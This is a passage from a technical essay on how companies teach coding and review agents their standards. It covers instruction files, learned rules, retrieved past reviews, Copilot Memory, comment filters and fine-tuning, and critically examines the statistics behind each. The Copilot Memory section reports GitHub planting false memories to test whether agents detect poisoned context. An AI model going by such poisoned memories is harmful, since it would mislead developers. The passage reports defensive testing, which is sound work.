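Even eight sessions may be too many. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were for generating code. In others, the agent reviewed pull requests or investigated incidents, so it had less opportunity to repeat a coding mistake. If only four sessions gave it a real opportunity, the upper limit rises to 53%.

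There was also no control group. If an agent without the rule made a certain mistake in 5% of sessions, eight sessions in a row would still be clean about two-thirds of the time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) did run a control in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recreating five past agent failures in copies of his own repository with and without the fix he had added for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure didn't happen even without the fix. Someone who had seen only the runs with the fixes would have credited them with preventing failures that the model no longer made. He ran each condition only three times, on a repository of mostly personal documents, so the proportions may not carry over to a company's code.

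Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group and propose running agents with and without the rules on the same tasks. They also claim that review shifted towards design. Only 14% of comments on 36 pull requests concerned style or mechanical errors, but they give no figure from before the rules for comparison.

### Rules that clash or go too far

The Microsoft team found one direct conflict among its rules. Rule 1 required code to dispose of every object of type IDisposable immediately after use. Rule 8 prohibited code from disposing of web clients that came from a shared factory, because the factory manages their lifetime. These clients are also IDisposable, so an agent couldn't obey both rules. Somebody noticed the conflict during a code review, and the team narrowed Rule 1. The automatic validation had missed it because it checks the file's sections and format,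 not whether the rules contradict each other.

PAY-07 could have the same problem. Suppose the company's logging team has a rule that every outgoing request needs a fresh identifier so that engineers can trace it. An agent may apply this rule to the idempotency key and bring back the double charge. The logging rule should name the tracing identifier and exclude idempotency keys. Before adding any rule, the company should search the file for others that cover the same code.

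A rule can also be wrong without contradicting another rule. In one of the Microsoft examples, an agent wrote a condition of the form "not A, or not B, or not C". Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty call this always true, and their rule requires "not A, and not B, and not C" instead. The original condition is always true only if A, B and C can't all hold at once, as when they test whether one variable equals three different values. In other code, "or" is correct. For example, a payment form should reject a request that lacks an amount, a currency or an account, but with "and" it would reject only requests that lack all three. The original review comment was presumably right about the code it addressed, but the rule, at least as printed, needs to say that it applies only when A, B and C can't all hold at once.

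### Rules that Cursor's software writes

At Microsoft, engineers write the rules. According to Zhao, Cursor has automated this for its reviewing agent, Bugbot, which draws on three signals from merged pull requests: reactions to its comments, developers' replies explaining what was wrong with them, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed.

Bugbot turns the signals into candidate rules and evaluates them against incoming pull requests. It can activate a candidate that gains enough support, and the rule influences reviews only after that. It can also disable an active rule that keeps attracting negative responses. People can edit or delete rules too.

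If Bugbot had missed the key inside the retry loop, the colleague's comment could have produced a candidate for PAY-07. But few pull requests change payment retry code, so it might take months for the candidate to get more support, while a rule about import order could get more support in a day. The company would also have to decide whether software may activate a rule without a person's approval.

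Cursor reports more than 44,000 learned rules from the about 110,000 repositories that have enabled the feature. That averages 0.4 rules per repository, so most repositories must have produced none. Bugbot may be cautious about creating rules, or many repositories may have too little feedback to learn from.

Neither these usage numbers nor Bugbot's 78% resolution rate shows that the rules work. Cursor reports that the rate was 52% in July 2025, but Zhao attributes the rise since then entirely to offline experiments, in which Cursor changed Bugbot, tested the effect on the resolution rate and kept the changes that raised it. Showing that learned rules work would require comparing similar repositories with the feature on and off.

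### Standards that nobody wrote down

Some standards rarely appear in review comments because everyone on the team already follows them. RepoNorm, built by He and colleagues, is designed to find such norms in the code, along with the explicit ones in contribution guides and configuration files.

The main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Two of Jinja's functions, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. A language model detects this pattern and proposes a rule that every function that reduces a list to one value should do the same. RepoNorm then lists the functions in the relevant file and checks them against the rule. `last`, `min` and `max` follow it, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm narrows the rule to functions that pick one element from the list, and checks again. It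 doesn't count `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because they share the same underlying code.

RepoNorm checks the project's Git history only to answer a specific question about a candidate norm, such as whether developers kept a behaviour when they moved the code. It does not accept or reject a norm based on past changes alone.

The payments company should copy the search for counterexamples, even if it writes its rules by hand. An engineer could list every place where the company's code resends a request and check which ones reuse a key. That list would include the exchange-rate code, so the exception would be in PAY-07 before any agent enforced the rule. However, a search of the code shows only what developers did, and they may have copied one old mistake into ten files. RepoNorm labels norms found this way "observed" to distinguish them from stated requirements.

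He and colleagues tested the norms on 121 programming tasks with three models. The share of applicable norms that the agents satisfied rose from 65.6% to 72.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 63.9% to 68.7% with Qwen 3.5 Flash, and from 57.6% to 63.4% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the gain came from norms about work that accompanies a change, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries, where DeepSeek's compliance rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Compliance with norms about how the code behaves did not clearly change, and the models already satisfied those 88% to 96% of the time. PAY-07 is a norm about behaviour, so these results support it less than they support a rule about changelogs.

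Each model's pass rate on the functional tests was also 6 to 9 percentage points higher with the norms, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The best model both passed every test and satisfied every applicable norm on only 10 of the 121 tasks.

RepoNorm's 86% precision is based on GPT-6 Astra judging 258 of 300 sampled norms correct. Two people checked a smaller sample, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 114 of the 126 norms they agreed on. One inaccurate field was enough to make a norm count as wrong. At 86% precision, about 20 of the roughly 142 norms the average repository received would contain an error. The norms also fully covered only 22% of those that mattered for the tasks. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the uncertain candidates, coverage rose to 53% and precision fell to 75%. Agents also used about a third more tokens with the norms than without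 them.

### Do instruction files help?

Most other studies have measured whether agents solve more tasks when a repository has an instruction file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. They ran four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20%.

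The agents did act on the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that instruction files are useful for specifying unusual practices, but that repository overviews, which agent developers recommend, don't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

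In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study was small, and Khatri calculates that it would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. His analysis of the runs that narrowly failed is more persuasive. The agents had usually chosen a poor design or made a mistake in the details, and more information about the repository wouldn't have prevented these failures.

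Other researchers have found benefits. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which agents finished faster and produced less text when the repository had an AGENTS.md file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* lists an evaluation in which the files improved task success. In Khatri's own results, one project's file may have saved time by warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task with the warning, compared with 3.7 times without it. Its average time on that project fell by about a quarter, though this is based on five tasks.

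These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. An instruction file can change how an agent works without making it better at programming. PAY-07 might prevent hundreds of double charges and have no effect on a benchmark, since ordinary tests pass with the key in either place. For a company with local standards, the share of changes that follow them is the better measure, and the evidence on compliance is more encouraging. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) examined real commits by coding agents and found that they complied with explicit instructions more often than not, but followed some consistently and others almost never. The company should therefore measure compliance with each rule, because agents could be ignoring PAY-07 even if average compliance is high.

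An organisation should also be careful about crediting a particular rule with a general improvement. Zarzycki cites a preprint by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules helped agents as much as carefully selected ones. If that holds up, some of the benefit may come from giving the agent any rules at all.

### What projects write in these files

Zarzycki's census covers 22,854 active public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, and the share was 59.6% among the 89 most popular. Among repositories with these files, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, and 98% had at least one rule. 74% had rules about code conventions, and 73% had rules about building the software. About half had instructions for the agent to verify its work before declaring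 it finished.

The topic figures are rough because language models assigned the topics, and their labels agreed with one another far more than with Zarzycki's. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand and matched the models on broad subject areas only 43% to 50% of the time. The sample also excludes private companies, whose files may be quite different.

About three-quarters of the instructions give no reason, and only 10.8% of the repositories with these files cite an incident or other evidence for any instruction. Zarzycki leaves open whether giving reasons changes what agents do. Reasons help the people who maintain the file, because someone who doesn't know why a rule exists can't easily tell when it has stopped being useful.

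### Keeping every rule or pruning

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty think a rule set should only grow. Their team refines rules but rarely removes them, so that no corrected mistake can return unnoticed. The downside seems small, since their instructions fill less than 5% of a 128,000-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which neither the length of the instruction file nor conflicting instructions had a statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

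Without deliberate pruning, growth doesn't stop at 18 rules. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for 67% of deleted instructions, and the files grew faster afterwards than before. Rewrites on that scale are a bad way to prune because they can delete important rules, such as one that prevents double charges, along with trivial ones.

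Chakrabarti argues that people keep old instructions because they have forgotten why they added them. Removing rules one at a time to test them can't replace that knowledge, because two rules may prevent the same mistake, which returns only when both are gone. To be certain, a team would have to test every combination, and 18 rules have 262,144 combinations. If the team has recorded the reason for a rule, it only has to check whether that reason still applies.

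He tested this in a simulation in which a language model maintained a set of writing instructions over 51 rounds, with only partial feedback about the requirements it was missing. The final set was 211% larger than necessary when the model kept no notes on its reasons, and 1.4% larger when it did. Both sets satisfied 44% of the requirements, so the notes shortened the instructions without making them more effective. In a small test on real repositories, however, pruning with such notes improved instruction-following by 17.7%.

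Old rules can also do harm. Agents tend to follow a written rule even when the current code contradicts it, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). On their project page, Gloaguen and colleagues warn that unnecessary requirements can make tasks harder, and recommend keeping human-written files to a minimum. There is therefore a stronger case for pruning rules than for continually adding them, provided the company removes them one at a time and for a stated reason.

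The payments company could give every rule a date for its next review. It can delete a rule when the code it governs is gone, and shorten one once an automatic check enforces it. It can also rerun old tasks without a rule, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did, to see whether a newer model still makes the mistake. By the same formula as before, three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. That may be enough evidence to drop a rule about punctuation. The company would need 299 clean runs in a row to show that double charges would occur in less than 1% of runs, and keeping a few lines about idempotency keys is much less work.

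## Supplying past reviews and remembered facts during a task

PAY-07 works as a written rule because the payments company can specify when code needs an idempotency key and when it doesn't. Other standards are harder to put into words. Suppose the company's reviewers care about the messages customers see when a payment fails. They have called one message too technical, asked for another to include whether the customer was charged, and objected to the blame placed on the customer's bank in a third. "Write clear error messages" is too vague to enforce, and a rule for every situation would fill pages. An agent might learn more from two old messages, the reviewers' objections to them and the versions they accepted.

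Retrieval can supply such examples when an agent needs them. It suits standards that depend on judgement. It also suits standards that rarely apply, because an instruction file would load them unnecessarily in most sessions. PAY-07 should stay in the instruction file even if the company also uses retrieval, because a search can fail to find it.

### From a past review to the agent's input

The company first has to make its past changes searchable by a program. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (Hong and Baik, 2025) describes RAG-Reviewer, which uses a model to turn each piece of reviewed code into an embedding and stores it with the code and the reviewer's comment. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) describes an agent that has a language model summarise each new commit and then embeds the summary. *Improving Code Localization with Repository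 Memory* (2025) uses keyword search over commit messages, which is simpler but depends on the messages being informative.

When a new pull request arrives, the program makes an embedding of it in the same way and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For embeddings u and v, it is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The program ranks the past changes by this number and discards those below a threshold. With invented figures and a threshold of 0.75, a new message about a declined card might produce these results:

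| Past change | Similarity | Goes to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Message for an expired card | 0.84 | Yes |
| Message for a failed refund | 0.77 | Yes |
| Error text in an internal log | 0.72 | No |
| Colour of the payment button | 0.31 | No |

A higher similarity threshold gives the agent fewer irrelevant examples but leaves more pull requests with no examples. No threshold can guarantee relevance. For example, code that fetches exchange rates may look almost identical to code that charges cards, so the agent could receive a past review about idempotency keys on a pull request where it doesn't apply.

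Finally, the program inserts the surviving examples in the agent's input, above the new code and the request to review it. An example from Hong and Baik shows why the model needs both the old review and the new code. A reviewer had written that a Java function should return `ReadOnlyArray` instead of `ReadOnlyArrayInterface` because the latter was internal. A model without retrieval named the right type but gave no reason. The search found a review of a nearly identical function. Its comment included the reason but was about `ReadOnlyDictionary`, so copying it would have been wrong. A model given both can take the reason from the old review and the type from the new code.

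Hong and Baik got better results by inserting more examples, but Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, found that one worked best. They scored comments with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a comment shares with the human reviewer's, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the CodeReviewer data, a small Llama model scored 12.32 with the single closest past review, 11.76 with the closest three and 10.81 with the closest five. Training may explain the difference, since Hong and Baik trained their model to use retrieved examples, while this Llama model had no extra training.

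In the control test by Meng and colleagues, the Llama model scored 5.84 with no example and 11.29 with a random one, so about 84% of the improvement came without any search for a similar case. Much of the benefit probably came from showing the model what a review looks like, since without an example it often just described the code. A company that tests retrieval should therefore include some runs with a random past review, or it may credit its search engine with an improvement that any example would have produced.

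### Atlassian's offline tests

Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports three experiments with Rovo Dev Code Reviewer, a commercial reviewing agent. The search for past reviews compares task descriptions instead of code. It starts from the pull request's ticket in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and looks for past tickets in the same repository with a similarity of at least 0.75. The agent then receives the earlier pull request's diff, review comments, or both.

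Few pull requests had a match. Atlassian's benchmark had 3,492 cases, and 2,620 of them had a valid Jira ticket, but only 220 had a similar enough predecessor for the test that used both kinds of context. Atlassian measured the agent's comments against those of human reviewers:

| Context | Cases | Precision, without and with | p-value | Recall, without and with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
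| Diff | 190 | 5.5%, 7.0% | 0.37 | 8.0%, 8.0% | 0.98 |
| Comments | 204 | 7.1%, 9.3% | 0.29 | 7.7%, 7.4% | 0.86 |
| Both | 220 | 5.9%, 8.3% | 0.17 | 7.3%, 9.8% | 0.21 |
| Both, with other repositories included | 245 | 5.6%, 8.0% | 0.13 | 8.4%, 9.0% | 0.73 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the context had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of these results comes close. Atlassian emphasises another measure, "Precision Perfect", which rose from 1.4% to 4.6%, or from 3 cases to 10, with both kinds of context (p = 0.03). This was the only one of 12 same-repository comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. If the context had no effect, 12 independent comparisons would produce at least one such result 46% of the time. These comparisons overlap, so the 46% is only a rough guide, but it is high enough that the result needs repeating.

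Atlassian concludes that neither diffs nor comments are sufficient alone. That may be true, but the samples are too small to show it.

The decision to search only within one repository also has weak statistical support. Atlassian writes that the gains disappeared when the search included other repositories, but only the gain in recall shrank, from 2.5 percentage points to 0.6. Precision rose by 2.4 points in both versions. Atlassian's better argument is that code from another repository has different file names, classes and frameworks. In two cases it examined closely, the outside examples either had no effect or made the review worse. Searching more widely added only 25 cases, so the company lost little by staying within one repository.

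### The live tests

The next experiment used real pull requests at Atlassian. Of about 3,000 runs, 270 had a linked Jira ticket, and 34 of those received past reviews. In those 34 runs, the resolution rate, which is the share of comments that led the author to change the code, was 59.3%, compared with 45.9% without past reviews. The share of runs in which an engineer rated a comment rose from 4% to 8.8%, but 8.8% of 34 runs is only three runs. The experiment was mainly useful for checking that the system worked before Atlassian tried it on customers.

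The external experiment was much larger, with 15,616 runs in four groups between 5 and 12 March 2026. Authors resolved 31.92% of comments in the 7,777 control runs, 36.86% in the runs with diffs alone, and 41.90% in the 875 runs with both diffs and comments.

The 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each run counts as a single observation, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. With the context, the agent posted slightly fewer comments (2.11 per run instead of 2.28), but authors resolved more of them (0.88 per run, up from 0.73), so the rate didn't improve just because the agent commented less.

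However, the two groups may have contained different kinds of pull request. All 875 runs had a similar predecessor, because otherwise there would have been nothing to insert. Atlassian doesn't report how many of the control runs had one. If it compared the 875 with every control run, most of them probably had none, as in the offline benchmark.

Changes with a predecessor could well be easier to review because they are more likely to be routine, and routine changes attract small, specific requests that an author can deal with quickly. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, authors resolve 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but fewer comments about design, so a different mix of changes could shift the resolution rate even if the agent hasn't improved. Teams that link every pull request to a ticket may also be more diligent about answering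 comments. The bias could go the other way if authors who have made a similar change before leave fewer obvious faults.

The control group's average is weak evidence about this. Suppose that, without any context, authors resolve 40% of comments on changes with a predecessor and 31% on other changes. If a tenth of the control comments are on changes with a predecessor, the control rate is 31.9%, almost exactly what Atlassian found. The context would then have added about 2 percentage points instead of 10.

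Atlassian could settle the question by searching for a predecessor to every pull request and, whenever the search finds one, deciding at random whether to give it to the agent. Both groups would then consist of changes with predecessors. To detect a 5-point gain reliably, the experiment would need around 1,500 comments, or roughly 725 runs, in each group. Atlassian collected 875 suitable runs in about a week, so two weeks might be enough. A third group could receive an unrelated past review, to separate the value of a precedent from the value of any example. Engineers could also judge a sample of comments without knowing which group they came from, because authors sometimes act on wrong comments.

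In one of Atlassian's examples, an agent reviewing automated tests warned that the code stored server responses without validating them first, an idea it took from a reviewer's comment on an earlier pull request. In another case, the agent corrected the type in a function for a sensor because a recent pull request had made the same correction for a neighbouring sensor. The developers accepted both suggestions. The second was based only on consistency with the earlier code, so it depends on that code being right.

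### Copilot Memory

Atlassian gives its agent old diffs and comments. GitHub Copilot's agents instead write and store short conclusions as they work. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* gives the example of a pull request that updates an API's version number in three places, in the client code, the server code and the documentation. The reviewing agent stores the fact that these numbers must match, along with a reason and citations to the three lines. If someone later changes only one of the numbers, the agent can point out the other two.

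At the start of a session, Copilot adds the repository's most recent memories to the agent's input. This design did not search for the memories most relevant to the task, though GitHub planned to add such a search. Before using a memory, the agent is supposed to open the lines it cites. If those lines contradict the memory or don't exist, the agent's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support a useful memory, the agent can store it again, which refreshes its date.

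According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates facts about a repository only when a user with write access has started the work, and uses them only in that repository. It deletes a fact that goes unused for 28 days, although successful use may restart that period. Repository owners can also review and delete facts. Copilot stores users' personal preferences too, which can apply across repositories, but the reviewing agent doesn't use them. Administrators have been able to switch the feature off for a single repository since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). That stops Copilot from reading or adding facts but doesn't delete the existing ones.

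The expiry date suits facts that agents use often. If nobody works on the payment retry code for two months, Copilot's record of how that code uses idempotency keys may expire just before somebody rewrites the code. The company shouldn't rely on this kind of memory to prevent rare but expensive mistakes.

GitHub tested the feature on users of both agents. People merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. For the reviewing agent, 77% of the feedback on comments was positive with memory and 75% without it. GitHub gives a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so the improvement in feedback is probably real, though small. It gives no sample sizes, but with two equal groups and independent ratings, a 2-point difference would need about 18,000 ratings in each group to produce that p-value.

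The merge rate is more impressive, but a team can merge code that breaks its standards. GitHub also doesn't say how it formed the groups. If "with memories" means only sessions that had memories available, the comparison has the same weakness as Atlassian's, because active repositories accumulate more memories and may also merge more of what their agents write. Randomly assigning users or repositories would avoid this, provided GitHub counted everyone in each group.

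### What a citation check can verify

GitHub was worried about outdated or malicious memories, so it planted false ones that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents noticed the contradictions in all its test cases and replaced the false memories, but doesn't say how many cases there were. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) makes the stronger claim that "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

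That promise is too strong, because the test covered only falsehoods that an agent can detect by opening a file. A citation check can verify that the code matches the memory, but not that the team wants the code to be that way. Suppose the payments company's old refund code creates a new key for every retry, and nobody has noticed. An agent stores the fact that refund retries use a new key and cites the correct line. The check will succeed every time, and the coding agent may copy the fault into the code for subscription renewals.

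The check can also reject a correct standard. The team decided after the outage to lengthen each wait between retries, but if most of the company's code still waits two seconds, a memory of that decision contradicts the lines it cites, and an agent might "correct" it back to two seconds. Other standards, such as a ban on writing card numbers to log files, have no obvious line to cite. The evidence for such standards is a decision by the team, so a memory should cite the design document or the outage report as well as the code. An engineer should confirm the memory before agents treat it as a requirement.

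### When memory makes an agent worse

Independent tests suggest that agents don't check their memories enough. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, not including Copilot's. An agent first worked through earlier tasks from a repository in order while the memory system recorded notes. The agent then attempted a new task from the same repository with those notes.

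On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, memory raised its success rate from 35.3% to an average of 39.9% when the history contained only related work, and to 38.8% when unrelated work was mixed in. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, its success rate was 94.0% without memory, 94.9% with related history and 93.5% with mixed history. The differences on these 50 tasks are small enough to be chance, but the overall benefit is modest either way. If the two groups are weighted by how common such tasks were in the benchmark, the agent solved about one more task in every hundred with memory and a mixed history than without memory.

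Chen and colleagues examined tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, and found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly influenced the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the correct file. In other cases, the old solution relied on outdated assumptions, or the agent changed more than the task required. Sometimes it kept following the memory after evidence contradicted it. A citation check might catch an outdated assumption, but it would do little to stop the agent from applying a true fact in the wrong place.

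Chen and colleagues also gave the agent the full records of its earlier work instead of summaries. It then needed about 34% fewer steps than with no history, probably because the records included failed attempts and test results that summaries leave out. However, the input was much longer. On the harder tasks, the agent read 16 to 33 million tokens per task, compared with about 6 million when it used a memory system. A company could try keeping each memory short but linking it to the original discussion, so that the agent can look up why the team rejected the alternatives.

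### Learning from attempts at past changes

Copilot stores what its agents happen to notice, whereas the agent in *Learning to Commit* learns more deliberately, by comparing its own work with past commits. A language model first describes each old task without revealing the solution. The agent attempts the task using the code as it was at the time, and only afterwards sees the human developer's change. It then updates a document of lessons, adding new ones and revising or retiring any that the change contradicts.

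At the payments company, the agent might attempt the old task of adding retries to refunds and put the key inside the loop. In the real change, the key is above the loop, so the agent records the difference as a lesson. This method focuses on mistakes the agent actually makes, and it can find conventions that reviewers never had to mention. However, some differences are accidental. A developer may have chosen a variable name on a whim, and one example can't show whether the team cares about it.

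The experiment used one internal repository, with 24 past changes for learning and 7 later ones for testing. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, learned from the changes either in sequence or in parallel, and used either all of them or only those in the same category as the test task, giving four combinations. The main measure was file overlap, the number of files that both the agent and the developer changed divided by the number that either changed. When the agent learned from all the changes in sequence, its overlap was 80%, compared with 61% without the lessons, and it took 57 steps instead of 72.

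That 19-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The agent without lessons attempted the same seven tasks in all four settings, yet its overlap varied from 61% to 72%. The largest gain came in the setting where that agent did worst. Averaged over the four settings, overlap was 78% with the lessons and 68% without them. The sample is only seven tasks, and file overlap doesn't show whether the code works.

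The results for code style were disappointing. Two language models compared the agents' changes with the developer's, and *Learning to Commit* breaks down their judgements for one setting. On logic, they preferred the agent with lessons in 50% of comparisons and the agent without them in 25%. On code style, they preferred the agent with lessons in only 27% and the agent without them in 38%. The agent with lessons seems to have learned more about where things belong in the repository than about how the team likes its code to look.

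The method also depends on which past changes the company chooses. The researchers used a repository where experts had approved every commit. The payments company should also exclude changes that it later had to revert or fix, such as the one that broke payments in its old app.

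## Training a filter or the model itself on review outcomes

Rules, retrieved reviews and memories change a model's input but not its weights. A company can also use its review history as training data. The smaller change is to leave the reviewing agent as it is and train a separate classifier to decide which of its draft comments to post.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian built such a classifier, the comment ranker, for Rovo Dev Code Reviewer. A large language model drafts comments from the diff, the pull request's description and the Jira ticket. The ranker scores each draft between 0 and 1, and the product posts those above a threshold that Atlassian chose through A/B tests.

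The ranker is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, an open-source model that suits classifying text and is much smaller than the models that write the comments. Atlassian labelled each old comment by whether the author later changed the line it was attached to, and trained the ranker to predict that label. Training reduces a number called the loss. For a classifier like this, the usual loss on one comment is

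loss = −[c × log(s) + (1 − c) × log(1 − s)]

Here s is the score, c is 1 if the author changed the line and 0 if not, and log is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the author changed the line and 2.30 if not, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

The first version learned from about 10,000 comments in a limited number of repositories, and developers resolved about 40% of the comments it let through. When Atlassian extended the product to all its own repositories, the rate fell to about 33%. Atlassian then retrained the ranker on more than 53,000 comments from the wider set, and the rate returned to about 40%, compared with about 45% for human reviewers' comments. Atlassian attributes the drop to the first version having learned from too narrow a sample. This is plausible, but comparing different periods can't rule out other causes. The payments company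 would run the same risk if it trained a filter on the payments team's comments and then used it for the website.

A separate filter can keep working after the model that writes the comments is replaced. When Atlassian switched from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, the resolution rate stayed about the same, even though Atlassian had trained the filter only on GPT-4o's comments.

The ranker's only input is the text of the comment. If the agent drafts "This creates a new key on every retry, so a lost reply could charge the customer twice," the comment gets the same score whether the code charges a card or fetches an exchange rate. The ranker can learn that authors usually act on warnings about double charges, but it can't check whether a particular warning is true. According to ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026), a separate language model also checks the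 facts in each comment. That helps, but in tests by Pan and colleagues, general models missed most of the wrong comments.

Another weakness of training on outcomes is that withheld comments have no outcome. If the ranker wrongly gives low scores to warnings about idempotency keys, code authors never see them, and the next set of training data contains nothing to correct the mistake. The company could check for such mistakes by posting a random 2% of the low-scoring drafts. Human reviewers might also notice what is missing, but they may be writing fewer comments themselves, as Atlassian reports that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments with the agent in use.

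### ByteDance's rules and its two trained models

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewing agent that more than 12,000 people at ByteDance use each week. Its 219 rules apply to five programming languages and cover security, defects, maintainability and performance. ByteDance took some rules from automatic checks that its developers already accepted often, and derived others by grouping human review comments on matters those checks couldn't handle, such as unclear code comments.

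The training data began as 120,000 comments from people and automatic checks. A language model removed chatter, kept human comments that matched a rule, and expanded brief remarks into full explanations with a suggested change. People then checked samples, checking more for rules with low precision. This produced about 18,000 examples for Go, another 18,000 for front-end languages and 5,000 for each remaining language.

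ByteDance trained two models. RuleChecker examines the changed code and drafts comments, and ReviewFilter gives a yes or no on whether to keep each comment. ByteDance added ReviewFilter because RuleChecker kept reporting faults that didn't exist. It once suggested removing an underscore from a variable name that had no underscore. Better training examples and reinforcement learning didn't eliminate such errors. ByteDance trained ReviewFilter mainly on people's judgements of whether earlier comments were correct, whereas Atlassian trained its ranker on what authors did.

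On a test set with 767 faulty pieces of code and 630 sound ones, ReviewFilter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. These percentages correspond to 349 correct comments out of 612 before filtering and 305 out of 465 afterwards, so the filter removed 103 wrong comments and 44 correct ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on which problems the 44 correct comments identified.

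Sun and colleagues credit much of the precision to the rules. A version they trained on the same amount of randomly chosen human comments reached only 16.8% precision before filtering. But the comparison favours the rules, because the test cases came from the same list of rules and a model would have scored lower for raising other valid points. ByteDance had also built both versions from the same language model that acted as the judge. The results from daily use are more convincing. People who checked samples found a precision of around 25% in the first three weeks, and up to 75% after ByteDance introduced the rules and the filter together.

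### Dropping the rules that authors ignore

Each week, the ByteDance team checks every rule's precision and resolution rate. It counts a comment as resolved if any flagged line changes in a later commit, and measures this over one-week periods. The benchmarks are a precision of around 65% and a resolution rate of around 25% over 14 days. If a rule has low precision, the team collects the failures and retrains the model. If a rule is usually correct but authors rarely act on its comments, the team may withdraw it, which doesn't require retraining because the system can block those comments.

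For the first ten weeks, the resolution rate in Go stayed at about 15% while precision rose, so developers didn't act more often just because more comments were correct. The rate had reached about 20% when the team started withdrawing rules in week 14, and 26.7% by week 18. The rate for human reviewers at ByteDance is 35% to 46%.

Dropping a rule can raise the share of comments that authors act on without improving any comments. Suppose authors act on 30% of 1,000 comments from one rule and 10% of 500 comments from another. The combined rate is 23%. If the company drops the weaker rule, the rate rises to 30%, but authors make 50 fewer fixes. That may be worthwhile if the rule's other 450 comments only annoyed people, but it would be a mistake if the 50 fixes prevented customers from being charged twice.

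ByteDance's own figures show why this matters:

| Subject of the comment | Share of comments | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Null pointer (use of a missing value) | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Unexplained numbers in code | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Unreleased resources | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| Errors in concurrent code | 0.7% | 17.9% |
| SQL injection (an attack through database queries) | 0.1% | 11.5% |

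Authors fixed spelling far more often than concurrency errors. The figure for SQL injection is very uncertain because it could represent just 3 comments out of 26. Some warnings about serious faults may also have been wrong. But a classifier trained on these outcomes will tend to score a spelling correction above a warning about concurrency. The payments company should therefore give important rules their own, lower thresholds and not let any program withdraw those rules automatically.

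### Supervised fine-tuning

A filter can stop an agent from posting a bad comment, but it can't make a coding agent put the idempotency key in the right place. For that, the company would have to change the coding agent's input or weights. The simplest way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good examples.

In the pull request about card payments, the input x is the engineer's first version together with her colleague's comment, and the target y is her corrected version. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so y is a sequence of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The loss is

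L = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed from t = 1 to T

Here, θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model gives the correct token y_t after the input x and the earlier target tokens y_<t. A token adds 1.61 to the loss if this probability is 0.2, and 0.22 if it is 0.8. Training adjusts θ to lower the total loss. Every target token contributes to the loss, so if the engineer also renamed a variable in her second commit, the model learns the new name along with the position of the key.

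ByteDance used a cheaper form of training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original table of weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (a / r) × B × A

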